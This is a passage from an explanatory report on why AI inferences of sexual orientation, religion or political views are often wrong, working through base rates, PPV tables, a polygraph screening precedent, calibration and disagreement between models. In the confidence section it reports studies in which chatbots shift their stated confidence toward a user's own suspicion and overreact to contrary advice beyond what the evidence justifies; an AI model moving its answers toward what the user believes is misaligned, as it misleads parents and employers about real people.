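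## Worked cases: a teenager and an employee

In the first case, a parent gives an AI system a 15-year-old's photographs or posts and gets the answer "gay". In the second, an employer runs a classifier on 5,000 staff to find out who holds a particular belief. Both cases use equal, round figures for sensitivity and specificity to keep the arithmetic short. The figures of 90 percent and above are higher than any that the studies of faces, likes and posts support.

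### A 15-year-old labelled "gay"

Suppose an AI infers that the teenager identifies as gay or lesbian. In the CDC's 2021 survey, 3.2 percent of American high school students did, or 32 in every 1,000. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity would flag about 29 of those 32 students and about 97 of the other 968. Only 23 percent of the students it flagged would be gay or lesbian.

Under the bell-curve assumption, a classifier needs an AUC of about 0.965 to reach 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Wang and Kosinski's best AUC was 0.91, and their one-photograph result for men implies 73 percent on both measures. At 73 percent, a classifier would flag about 23 gay students and 261 others, so 8 percent of its flags would be right. That share would fall to 6 percent with their one-photograph figure for women and to 5 percent with the lower AUC that Dawei Wang found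 for men.

The base rate could be higher. The newest separate figure for gay and lesbian students is 4.0 percent, from 2023. At that rate, 27 percent of flags would be right at the higher accuracy and 10 percent at the lower. The CDC's report on its 2025 survey omitted results for LGBTQ+ students, according to PhillyVoice's *The mental health of high school students continues to improve* (2026), and Twenge's percentages for that year mostly combine gay and bisexual students. The 2025 response rate was 30.6 percent, lower than in 2023, according to Berliner Zeitung's *US-Daten*.

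Another national survey suggests that 3.2 percent is reasonable. *Multiple and frequent tobacco product use by sexual minority youth* reports that 2.9 percent of middle and high school students identified as gay or lesbian in 2023, while 13.5 percent declined to answer. Leaving out those who declined gives 3.4 percent.

Location can matter more than the choice of survey. *Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance*, the CDC's report on its 2017 survey, gives shares from 1.7 to 6.4 percent across 30 states. At those base rates, between 13 and 38 percent of flags from the 90 percent classifier would be correct. At 7 percent, the top of the range suggested earlier for a boy in high school, 40 percent would be correct. At all of these base rates, the flagged teenager is probably not gay.

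### The same flag read as "not heterosexual"

The parent may only want to know whether the teenager is not straight. Windy City Times' *CDC one in four high schoolers identifies as LGBTQ* (2023) reports that 12.2 percent of students in the 2021 survey identified as bisexual, 5.2 percent were questioning and 3.9 percent described themselves some other way. Adding the 3.2 percent who were gay or lesbian gives 24.5 percent, or 245 students in 1,000.

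If the classifier were 90 percent accurate for this broader claim, it would correctly flag about 221 of those students and wrongly flag about 76 of the 755 who are heterosexual. About 74 percent of its flags would be right. At 73 percent accuracy, it would flag 179 correctly and 204 wrongly, so 47 percent of its flags would be right.

A general warning that such labels are mostly false would therefore be wrong when a good classifier makes a broad claim. Even the weaker classifier's broad labels would be right almost half the time. The warning has to specify which label it covers, because with the same students and error rates, 23 percent of "gay or lesbian" labels would be correct, compared with 74 percent of "not heterosexual" labels.

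The 74 percent figure assumes that the classifier flags bisexual and questioning students, and those who describe themselves some other way, as often as it flags gay students. Wang and Kosinski's study can't support that assumption. It tested only gay and straight adults, so it gives no error rate for the other groups, which make up 213 of the 245 students the broader label covers.

If the 90 percent figures hold for gay and straight students, the share of flags that correctly mark a student as "not heterosexual" depends on how often the classifier flags the other 213 students, which is unknown. That share would be 64 percent if the classifier flagged half of them, and 40 percent if it flagged 10 percent, the same rate as for straight students. For the weaker classifier, the share would fall from 47 percent to 28 percent if it flagged those 213 students only as often as straight ones.

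The rate at which the classifier flags bisexual students is unknown. If it flagged half of the 213 bisexual students instead of a tenth, the share of its flags that correctly identify a gay or lesbian student would fall from 23 to 14 percent. A developer could make the broader label look more accurate by flagging more bisexual students, but a parent who took a flag to mean "gay" would then be wrong more often.

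The parent also has to decide whether a student who is unsure counts as "not heterosexual". If unsure students don't count, the base rate is 19.3 percent and 68 percent of the better classifier's flags are right, again assuming it works equally well for all the groups counted.

A 15-year-old is usually in ninth or tenth grade, where the broader base rate may now be lower. Metro Weekly reported that 11 percent of ninth graders and 14 percent of tenth graders identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual in 2025. At those rates, the 90 percent classifier would be correct for 53 percent of the ninth graders it flagged and 59 percent of the tenth graders. The results differ more by sex. Across all grades, the classifier would be correct for 72 percent of the girls it flagged and 40 percent of the boys, so widening the claim helps much less when the teenager is a boy.

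### When the answer is "no"

Negative results are usually right, mainly because most students aren't gay. In a group of 1,000 students with a base rate of 3.2 percent, the 90 percent classifier leaves about 3 gay students and 871 others unflagged, so 0.4 percent of the unflagged students are gay. The 73 percent classifier leaves about 9 gay students and 707 others unflagged, raising that share to 1.2 percent.

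Without the classifier, the parent could guess "not gay" and have a 96.8 percent chance of being right. A negative answer from the weaker classifier raises that to 98.8 percent, a gain of only two percentage points. If the teenager is gay, the same classifier has a 27 percent chance of giving the wrong answer.

The AI would do worse with gay teenagers who hide their orientation. If it identified only 40 percent of them, as in the hypothetical example in the previous section, a negative answer would lower the probability that a teenager is gay only from 3.2 to 2.6 percent.

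A negative answer is less reliable for the broader claim. Of the students the 73 percent classifier did not flag, 11 percent would be something other than heterosexual, compared with 3.5 percent for the better classifier. Both figures again assume the same sensitivity for every group.

A refusal or an answer of "I can't tell" is not a negative result. It leaves the probability that the person is gay unchanged, unless the system responds that way at different rates for gay and straight people.

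### An employer with 5,000 staff

Suppose that 50 of 5,000 staff, or 1 percent, belong to a minority religion. That is close to the share of people in England and Wales who are Sikh. A classifier with 95 percent sensitivity and specificity flags about 48 of the 50 and about 248 of the other 4,950, so only 16 percent of the people it flags belong to the religion.

The classifier in this example is extremely accurate. Under the bell-curve assumption, 95 percent on both measures requires an AUC of about 0.99. Even at 99 percent, which requires an AUC of about 0.9995, the employer would get about 50 correct flags and 50 false ones. At 80 percent, which is closer to GPT-4o's best results on the politics of Reddit users, the employer would get 40 correct flags and 990 false ones, so only 4 percent of the flags would be correct.

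A classifier's flags are more often right when the political view it infers is common. If half of a 5,000-person staff support a party, a classifier with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity flags 2,000 supporters and 500 others, so 80 percent of its flags are right. If only 15 percent support the party, it flags 600 supporters and 850 others, so 41 percent are right.

The party search looks much better than the search for the minority religion if the employer considers only the PPV, but it mislabels more people. When half the staff support the party, it wrongly flags 500 employees, about twice as many as the 95 percent classifier did in the religious search. It also misses 500 supporters, so one in five unflagged employees supports the party.

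### Screening everyone and asking about one person

Screening all 5,000 staff produces a list of almost 300 names for the minority religion. If the employer knows that only about 50 people in the company are likely to belong to that religion, they can tell from the list's length that most of the names must be wrong, without checking any of them.

A manager who asks about one employee gets a single answer and so can't compare the number of correct and false flags. If that employee is a typical member of the same workforce, the system has about a 1 percent chance of flagging them correctly and a 5 percent chance of flagging them falsely. So a flag still has only a 16 percent chance of being right. Usually the system will raise no flag, which can make it seem careful even though most of its flags are false.

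Splitting the questions among many managers hides the total number of errors without reducing it. If 100 managers each ask about 50 different employees, they still get about 248 false flags in total, or two or three each. A firm with only 50 employees would also get two or three false flags on average. If each employee independently had a 1 percent chance of belonging to the religion, there would be a 60 percent chance that nobody in the firm belonged to it.

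If 1,000 parents each asked the 90 percent classifier about their own child, a typical high school student, it would correctly label 29 of the students gay and wrongly label 97 others gay. All 126 parents would see the same answer, with no sign that most of those answers were false.

A question about one person can start from a higher probability if there is real evidence about that person. Suppose 10 percent of the employees who take a certain religious holiday off belong to the minority religion, ten times the share in the whole workforce. If the 95 percent classifier had the same error rates for these employees, 68 percent of those it flagged would belong to the religion. But if the classifier relied on posts about the holiday, this calculation would count the same evidence twice. Choosing to ask about someone doesn't raise the probability, and neither does a hunch unconnected to the person's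 religion.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

More than twenty years ago, a US government advisory body published a similar calculation about polygraphs, which the US Department of Energy was using to screen employees at its laboratories for spies. A polygraph records physical responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner infers from changes in those responses whether the person is lying.

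The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, who take a test with an accuracy index (AUC) of 0.90. If the threshold is low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. Only about one in 200 of the 1,606 people who fail is a spy.

With a much stricter threshold, the number of people who fail drops to 41, of whom 2 are spies and 39 are loyal employees. The other 8 spies pass. The test then classifies more than 99.5 percent of all employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9 percent.

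The figures are consistent with the method used for the face classifiers. At an AUC of 0.90, the bell-curve assumption gives about 1,660 false positives at the lower threshold and 40 at the stricter one. The likelihood ratio of a failed test rises from 5 to about 51 between the two thresholds. When only one person in 1,000 is a spy, a ratio of 51 raises the probability that someone who fails the test is a spy to just 5 percent, though the same ratio would be very strong evidence for a common trait.

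An index of 0.90 was higher than the median of 0.86 in the laboratory data that the National Research Council examined, and the Council thought that the studies almost certainly overstated accuracy in the field. The studies it used to measure accuracy also involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes, so participants knew exactly what an honest answer would be. Screening questions can be vaguer. An honest employee who is asked whether they have ever revealed secrets to an unauthorized person may be unsure whether some past conversation counts.

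The Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents could tell lies from truth at rates well above chance, but that this didn't justify using them for screening. A manager who asks whether one employee is disloyal, with no incident to investigate, is still screening, and is asking a vague question about a rare trait. The question "Has she lost her faith?" has the same weakness.

The Council also cited evidence that truthful people may show the polygraph responses expected of liars if others believe they are guilty, or if they belong to a stigmatized group. If so, the false positive rate is higher for people an examiner already suspects. A face classifier could similarly misclassify straight boys who don't fit gender stereotypes, though because of their appearance rather than nervousness.

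The National Academies, which included the Council, announced the findings under the headline *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002). The Department of Energy later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Private employers also used polygraphs until Congress restricted them. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that, before then, an estimated 400,000 workers a year suffered adverse consequences after wrongly failing a test.

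The polygraph example is a closer precedent for the minority religion than for the political party, but its spies are ten times rarer than members of that religion. If 100 of the 10,000 employees had been spies, 80 of them would have failed at the lower threshold, along with 1,584 loyal employees. About 5 percent of those who failed would have been spies, so the poor result isn't due only to the rarity of spies.

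The Council saw some value in polygraph screening despite its errors, because people who believe the test works may confess or be deterred. A secret search of employees' posts has no such effect.

A second test can remove many of the false positives. The Council noted that doctors often screen with an imperfect test when a more accurate follow-up exists, but it found no such follow-up for the polygraph. Suppose the employer in the religious search ran a second 95 percent classifier on everyone the first one flagged. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, about 45 correct flags and 12 false ones would remain, so 78 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. Two classifiers that read the same posts are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be much smaller.

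### The results and the assumptions behind them

The table shows how many people in each group the classifier flags correctly and how many it flags wrongly. The last column gives the share of unflagged people who have the trait. The rows for "not heterosexual" assume that the classifier works equally well for students who are gay, bisexual or questioning, or who describe themselves some other way.

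| Claim and group | Base rate | Sensitivity / specificity | Correct flags | False flags | PPV | Unflagged people who have the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay or lesbian, 1,000 students | 3.2% | 90% / 90% | 29 | 97 | 23% | 0.4% |
| Gay or lesbian, 1,000 students | 3.2% | 73% / 73% | 23 | 261 | 8% | 1.2% |
| Not heterosexual, 1,000 students | 24.5% | 90% / 90% | 221 | 76 | 74% | 3.5% |
| Not heterosexual, 1,000 students | 24.5% | 73% / 73% | 179 | 204 | 47% | 11% |
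| Minority religion, 5,000 staff | 1% | 95% / 95% | 48 | 248 | 16% | 0.05% |
| Minority religion, 5,000 staff | 1% | 99% / 99% | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.01% |
| Party supporter, 5,000 staff | 50% | 80% / 80% | 2,000 | 500 | 80% | 20% |
| Party supporter, 5,000 staff | 15% | 80% / 80% | 600 | 850 | 41% | 4% |
| Spy, 10,000 employees | 0.1% | 80% / 84% | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Spy, 10,000 employees | 0.1% | 20% / 99.6% | 2 | 39 | 5% | 0.08% |

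For the teenager, the PPV depends most on whether the claim is "gay or lesbian" or "not heterosexual". For "gay or lesbian", specificity matters much more than sensitivity. Lowering only the specificity from 90 to 73 percent cuts the PPV from 23 to 10 percent, while lowering only the sensitivity cuts it to 19 percent. The base rate matters at least as much as specificity, because raising it from 3.2 to 7 percent increases the PPV from 23 to 40 percent. For "not heterosexual", the largest uncertainty is how often the classifier flags students who are neither gay nor straight, which alone can move the PPV between 40 and 74 percent.

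For the minority religion, the PPV depends mostly on specificity. A classifier that caught all 50 members but still flagged 5 percent of everyone else would have a PPV of 17 percent, only slightly above the original 16 percent. If it kept its 95 percent sensitivity but flagged only 1 percent of everyone else, the PPV would be 49 percent. With the original sensitivity and specificity, doubling the base rate to 2 percent would raise the PPV to 28 percent. An employer should therefore care much more about how often the classifier flags people outside the religion than about how many members it finds.

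When an employer infers whether an employee supports the party, the base rate affects the PPV most, and the employer may know it only roughly. With sensitivity and specificity both at 80 percent, the PPV is 39 percentage points lower if 15 percent of the staff support the party than if half do. If half do, lowering both sensitivity and specificity to 72 percent, the more cautious figure for Reddit users who rarely write about politics, reduces the PPV by only 8 points.

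The base rate also matters most in the spy example. If one employee in ten were a spy, about 36 percent of the people who failed at the lower threshold would be spies. At the original base rate, the stricter threshold raises that share from 0.5 to 5 percent but lets six more of the ten spies pass.

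## What a confidence score does and does not say

The worked cases treated the system's answer as a yes or a no, but many systems also show a percentage. A parent who sees "gay, 90% confident" will probably read this as a 90 percent chance that their son is gay. At least four different numbers can appear in that form, and the parent can't assume that any of them is the chance that he is gay.

### Four kinds of "90 percent"

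An *output probability* is the number a classifier calculates from a photograph or a set of posts. If training went well, this number estimates the share of people with the trait among those who match on the features the classifier uses, in a group with the same make-up as the training data.

A *rank* compares the person with others in a test set. A man can score higher than 90 percent of the men tested and still probably be straight. In Kosinski and Wang's simulation of 1,000 men, only 34 percent of those ranked 31st to 100th were gay.

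A *token probability* is the probability a language model calculates for each possible next word or part of a word as it writes. A developer can look up the probability the model gave to "yes" rather than "no", but it may need rescaling. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, got the best match with one model's accuracy by dividing its internal scores by 3.3. When there are two possible answers, this turns a raw 90 percent into 66 percent and a raw 99.9 percent into 89 percent.

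A *stated confidence* is a number that a chatbot writes when someone asks how sure it is. The 1-to-5 ratings that Lee and colleagues collected are a coarse version. The wording of the question may affect the number. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for a percentage and also how many times out of ten they would call a statement true. It cites evidence that written percentages can be better calibrated than token probabilities, so a written number isn't necessarily the least reliable of the four.

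### Correcting a score from a balanced sample

A classifier trained on a balanced sample produces probabilities that are right, at best, for a group in which half the people have the trait. The odds in such a group are 1 before any evidence, so the odds after the evidence equal its likelihood ratio. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9, which means that the evidence in the photograph is nine times as common among gay people as among straight people in the training data. To find the probability in a real group, multiply the score's odds by the odds of the trait in that group:

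corrected odds = score / (1 − score) × base rate / (1 − base rate)

At a base rate of 4 percent, the corrected odds are 9 × 4/96 = 0.375, which is a probability of 27 percent. The table gives the corrected probability for other scores and base rates.

| Score from a balanced sample | 4% base rate | 3.2% base rate | 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4% | 3.2% | 1% |
| 0.80 | 14% | 12% | 4% |
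| 0.90 | 27% | 23% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 44% | 39% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 80% | 77% | 50% |

The hypothetical classifier with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity also had a PPV of 27 percent at a 4 percent base rate. That figure is an average over everyone the classifier flags, while the corrected score applies only to people who score exactly 0.90.

The corrected probability is above 50 percent only when the original score is above one minus the base rate. To pass 50 percent, a parent would need a score above 0.96 at a base rate of 4 percent, and an employer asking about a religion held by 1 percent of staff would need one above 0.99.

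If the training sample was not balanced, correcting the score also requires dividing its odds by the odds of the trait in that sample. If a quarter of the people in the training data were gay, or odds of 1 to 3, a score of 0.90 would imply a likelihood ratio of 27, and the corrected probability at a 4 percent base rate would be 53 percent. The same score can therefore indicate twice as high a probability from one classifier as from another, and a requester who doesn't know the make-up of the training data can't correct for the difference.

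Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the general formula. His theorem concerns true probabilities, so a corrected score is only as good as the original. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, call the formula well known and test it on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on 1,000 cases, half from each of two classes, and applied it to new groups with various proportions. When one class made up 10 percent of the new group, the correction raised the network's accuracy from 90.1 to 94.0 percent. When the new group was also evenly split, the correction made no difference.

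Saerens and colleagues also show how to estimate an unknown base rate from the scores of everyone in the new group. Their method estimated 14.7 percent for a class that actually made up 10 percent of the group, so it can overstate how common a rare trait is. It doesn't help a parent who has only one son's score.

The correction assumes that the training data and the new group differ only in their proportions of gay and straight people. Gay people in the new group must look like those in the training data, and the same must hold for straight people. Saerens and colleagues consider this assumption natural when researchers choose training examples only by class. Dating-site photographs don't meet that condition, because users choose them themselves. Suppose the evidence behind a score of 0.90 is nine times as common among gay men as among straight men on a dating site, but only three times as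 common among gay teenagers as among straight ones in family photographs. At a base rate of 3.2 percent, the correct probability for a teenager with that score would be 9 percent, not the 23 percent that the correction gives.

### Calibration belongs to a population

Probabilities are *calibrated* in a population if they match the frequencies observed there. For example, 30 percent of the people given a probability of 30 percent have the trait. Researchers often measure this by sorting people into bins with similar scores and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its members who have the trait. The average gap, weighted by the number of people in each bin, is the *expected calibration error*.

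A classifier that is perfectly calibrated on a balanced sample can be badly calibrated in a school, where perhaps only 23 percent of the students who score 0.90 are gay. A calibrated score can also be uninformative. If 3.2 percent of students are gay, a system that gives every student a probability of 3.2 percent is perfectly calibrated, but a parent learns nothing from it about any particular student.

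A score can be right for a whole population and wrong for the groups within it. Suppose 1,000 boys each get a corrected score of 30 percent, and 300 of them are gay. The score is perfectly calibrated for the 1,000 boys together. But suppose also that half of the boys posted their own photographs, and 225 of those 500 (45 percent) are gay, while the other half appear in pictures their parents took, and 75 of those 500 (15 percent) are gay.

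Checking calibration separately in each half would reveal that problem, but the reference class problem arises again because every boy also belongs to other groups, such as his age group and his congregation. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects to the common claim that a score calibrated within each group means the same thing for every member, because the claim moves from a fact about groups to a probability for one person without an argument to connect them.

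Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, describe *multicalibration*, a method that makes a model's predictions match the data in many overlapping groups at once. Even this doesn't settle the probability for each person, because two models can pass the same checks and still disagree about many individuals. In the paper's example, nobody could use weather records alone to tell a world in which every day has a 50 percent chance of rain from one in which half the days, chosen at random in advance, are certain to be wet.

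An individual's probability has no agreed definition. *On Individual Risk* (2014) compares nine interpretations of probability and what each implies about one person's risk. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem, because different methods may be calibrated on different sets of cases, and people can choose one that should be calibrated on the set they care about.

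That advice is sensible when such a method exists. A weather forecaster, for example, can check thousands of past forecasts for the same city. But none of the face studies described earlier measured calibration in a group like the one the parent cares about, teenagers who may not have come out and whose photographs come from a family album.

### Accurate models can disagree about one person

Two models can perform almost equally well overall and still give one person very different scores. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines as the ability of a prediction problem to admit competing models with conflicting predictions.

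*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example with 400 artificial cases. Two models had AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89 and gave the same yes-or-no answer for every case. But one model gave a particular case a probability of 9.3 percent, and the other gave it 40.0 percent. If that case were a person, the overall figures would not show which score to believe.

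They then looked for the same problem in real data from medicine, lending and criminal justice. For each person, they searched for a model that performed almost as well as the best one but changed that person's estimate by at least 20 percentage points. They found such a model for 35.3 percent of people in a breast-cancer data set, 51.4 percent in a rearrest data set and 95.8 percent in an apnea data set.

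These figures are a worst case, because the search could use a different rival model for each person. Replacing the best model with any single rival would change at most 3.6 percent of the breast-cancer estimates, 5.4 percent of the rearrest estimates and 1.2 percent of the apnea estimates by that much. A requester who tries two good classifiers may therefore find that they usually agree. Their agreement is weak reassurance, because other equally good models might score the same person differently.

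Watson-Daniels and colleagues found more conflict between estimates for people with unusual combinations of characteristics and for people whose scores were near 50 percent. In the rearrest data, 98 percent of Hispanic people could get a conflicting estimate, compared with 49 percent of white people and 39 percent of African Americans. In data sets where few people had the outcome, those people often had conflicting scores. If the same is true of sexual orientation, a classifier's scores may be least stable for the gay teenagers it is supposed to find.

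Two models' probabilities can also differ because the models use different information. Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* that valid medical methods can give the same patient very different risks when they use different risk factors. A model that uses an employee's posts and another that uses the employee's name could both be calibrated and still give quite different probabilities that the employee is Muslim.

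*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of several medical tasks, found that models with statistically indistinguishable performance gave the same patient different predictions. Predictions from models with more capacity conflicted less. Combining several models and declining to answer in some cases made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable.

Roth and colleagues go further and argue that two equally accurate models that disagree widely can't both be the best available. Suppose model A gives a group of 1,000 boys an average probability of 40 percent and model B gives the same boys 10 percent. If researchers find that 15 percent of the boys are gay, they can make model A more accurate by lowering its probabilities for these boys by 25 points on average. They can then look for another group on which the models differ, and repeat the process until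 the two agree about almost everyone.

This is a good answer to the charge that such scores are arbitrary, but it guarantees only that the models agree, not that they are right. It also requires knowing how many people in each group have the trait, which is difficult when many of them hide it. And the models may still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest giving those cases more time and human judgement, or giving the person the benefit of the doubt. A parent or employer who has run only one model can't know whether theirs is one of those cases. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that disagreement matters in practice because conflicting predictions leave it unclear what to do when only one action can be taken.

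### Confidence that changes during a conversation

A chatbot's confidence can change even when it has received no new information about the person. Kumaran and colleagues tested this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a Google model from 2025. They gave it 2,000 questions with two possible answers, such as which of two figures was a city's latitude, and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. Then they asked each question again, sometimes showing the model its first answer and sometimes hiding it. They also invented a second model and varied whether it agreed with the first answer and how accurate it was said to be.

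The researchers used Bayes' theorem to calculate an ideal final confidence from the model's starting confidence and the stated accuracy of the advice. When the model was given no advice and its first answer was hidden, its final confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of the ideal on average. When it was given no advice but its first answer was visible, its confidence was 21 points too high, and it never changed its answer.

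Disagreement, by contrast, lowered the model's confidence too much. When its first answer was hidden, contrary advice made the model switch 85 percent of the time and left its confidence in that answer 30 points too low. On average, it reacted to contrary advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, but to supporting advice only about 1.1 times as strongly. If a model is 80 percent confident and an adviser who is right 70 percent of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63 percent. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to about 37 percent.

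GPT-4o showed both patterns. OpenAI's o1-preview also tended to stick to an answer it could see, but the researchers couldn't test the rest because they had no access to the probabilities they needed. The questions were about geography, so the effects may differ in size for questions about people. Still, when a parent asks "How sure are you?", the model can usually see its first answer, and a parent who replies "I don't think so" is giving it contrary advice. In either case, the model may change its percentage more than the evidence about the son justifies.

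The requester's own opinion can have a similar effect. Atwell and colleagues asked models to estimate probabilities in tasks such as predicting how a conversation would end. Because an opinion can be real evidence, as a parent's suspicion may be, they compared the models' answers when the prompt gave no opinion, when it reported an unnamed person's prediction, and when the user made that prediction. They found robust evidence that models moved towards the user's view by more than its value as evidence would justify. When a model already tended to overreact to evidence, this shift usually made its errors worse. If a parent begins with "I think my son is gay", the chatbot's confidence may therefore partly reflect the parent's own suspicion.

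### Whether chatbots use base rates

A chatbot could in principle do the base-rate calculation itself, but recent tests of whether chatbots do so have had mixed results. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on pairs of questions that differed only in whether they contained something known to bias people's judgement. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average shift was 2.7 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 4.3 for GPT-4o-mini and 7.7 for Llama-3.3-70B. These shifts are small compared with the 63-point error of reading 27 percent as 90. But the tasks mixed base-rate neglect with other biases, such as being influenced by an irrelevant number, so the average could hide larger errors on base rates alone. Prompts meant to reduce the bias lowered accuracy on these tasks by 4.4 percent.

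The models did better at recognising when they had too little information. In ambiguous social situations where the right answer was "cannot be determined", they gave that answer 83 to 91 percent of the time. When someone asks a chatbot about a person's orientation, that answer is more useful than an unsupported percentage.

Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, tested judgements about individuals directly. They took experiments that Cao and colleagues had run on people in 2019 and repeated them with GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment, each model gave 420 responses about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. The model first estimated the chance that the man was the doctor. The researchers then told it that one of the two had performed surgery and asked for a new estimate. They also asked it to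 estimate how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so they could calculate what its new estimate should have been.

Both models' answers were close to correct, as people's had been. Before the surgery was mentioned, GPT-4o typically gave a 73 percent chance that the man was the doctor and Claude about 67 percent, so both estimates reflected the fact that more doctors are men. Afterwards, the estimates moved in the right direction by nearly the right amount.

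But in at least 99 percent of trials the models estimated that exactly 0 percent of nurses perform surgery, while people tended to allow for some exceptions. That estimate makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the correct answer 100 percent, whatever the base rate. Assuming there are no exceptions would be a much more serious mistake with a rare trait. Suppose 30 percent of gay boys follow a certain page. A chatbot that assumes no straight boys follow it will conclude that a boy who does is certainly gay. But if 1 percent of straight boys follow it, the likelihood ratio is 30, and at a base rate of 3.2 percent the probability that he is gay is only about 50 percent.

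The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. When Claude began by estimating how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, all 210 of its final answers were 100 percent. When it made those estimates last, its typical final answer was 95 percent.

In another experiment, the models made similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant. They then rated "Person X", who said that a man who had performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who had. On a scale from 1 to 7, human participants typically rated Person X 3 to 4 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness. GPT-4o typically gave 2 and Claude gave 1. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used base rates themselves.

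That judgment may be too harsh. The models in the hospital experiment had estimated that nurses never perform surgery. If that is true, a man and a woman who have both performed surgery must both be doctors, and Person X is wrong. The models' low ratings for accuracy were at least consistent with those estimates. Still, the result suggests that a requester can't reliably tell from a chatbot's disapproval of using base rates whether it uses them.

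All of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When higher confidence means higher accuracy

Confidence scores often contain useful information. In the geography test by Kumaran and colleagues, the model's confidence had an AUC of 0.88 for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the expected calibration error after rescaling was 9 percentage points. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o's guesses about people's politics were also more accurate when it reported higher confidence. Someone with many answers to check has good reason to trust the most confident ones first.

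A system can rank people correctly and still give them all the wrong percentages. For example, if three men have scores of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.99 from a balanced sample, their corrected probabilities at a base rate of 1 percent are 4, 8 and 50 percent. The order doesn't change, so the AUC is the same for both sets of numbers, even though all three scores are well above 50 percent and none of the corrected probabilities is above it.

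Elkan describes a common type of classifier, naive Bayes, that treats every clue as independent. It tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Suppose a boy's photograph contains three clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, that all reflect the same style of dress. The classifier multiplies the ratios to get 27 and gives the boy a score of 0.96, but if the three clues amount to only one, the score should be 0.75. Corrected for a 4 percent base rate, the first score becomes a probability of 53 percent and the second becomes 11 percent. The boy would still rank above boys with none of these clues, so the ranking wouldn't reveal the mistake.

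The only way to check a percentage is to find many people with about the same score, from the population that matters, and count how many have the trait. This is hardest for very high scores, where small errors matter most. If a score of 0.99 should be 0.97, then in a balanced sample 3 in 100 people with that score would lack the trait instead of 1 in 100, a difference that is easy to miss in a small test. For a religion held by 1 percent of staff, this error would reduce the corrected probability from 50 to about 25 percent.

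Even a percentage that passes this check is an average over everyone who gets the same score. If 27 percent of them are gay, then 27 percent is the best estimate of the chance that a boy with that score is gay when nothing else is known about him. What his parents know about him could make the right figure higher or lower.

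## Deciding whether anything should follow from the result

Suppose a parent correctly calculates that a flagged teenager has a 23 percent chance of being gay. The parent still has to decide what to do. Doctors routinely act on positive results that are less likely to be right than this one, and Kosinski and Wang themselves compare their classifier's accuracy to that of mammograms, which they put at 85 percent.

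### The comparison with mammograms

The numerical comparison with mammography is fair. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, reports sensitivities from 55 to 91 percent and specificities from 84 to 97 percent. Kosinski and Wang's best AUC for men, 0.91, implies a sensitivity and specificity of about 83 percent each.

Most positive mammograms are false alarms too. In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, 8.2 percent of yearly digital mammograms led doctors to recall a woman who did not have cancer. If 5 in every 1,000 women screened had cancer and the mammograms found all five, only about 6 percent of the recalled women would have it. *Digital breast tomosynthesis compared to diagnostic mammographic projections*, a review of follow-up imaging, uses 21 percent for that share. Both figures are below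 the teenager's 23 percent, yet doctors follow up on positive mammograms, so a low PPV alone doesn't show that a result should be ignored.

The recall is justified because follow-up imaging finds 92 to 94 percent of the cancers among recalled women, according to the same review, and doctors can then examine the tissue with a biopsy. The woman also agreed to the screening, she gets the result, and early treatment may save her life. A teenager whose parent uploads his photograph has not agreed to anything, and the result goes to his parent. There is also nothing to treat, because being gay is not an illness.

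Repeated screening produces many false alarms even under these conditions. Over ten years of digital mammograms, 56 percent of women screened yearly can expect at least one false alarm, compared with 38 percent of those screened every two years. The yearly figure is close to the 58 percent that ten independent tests would give. A parent who keeps trying new photographs also becomes more likely to get a false alarm. With a 10 percent false positive rate, ten photographs would produce at least one flag for 65 percent of straight boys if the errors were independent, and for fewer if they were correlated.

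### Why a denial doesn't settle it

No follow-up test can confirm an inference about someone's sexual orientation or beliefs the way a biopsy can confirm a cancer screening result. The only further direct evidence is what the person says, and a requester who already has a flag may take a denial as concealment.

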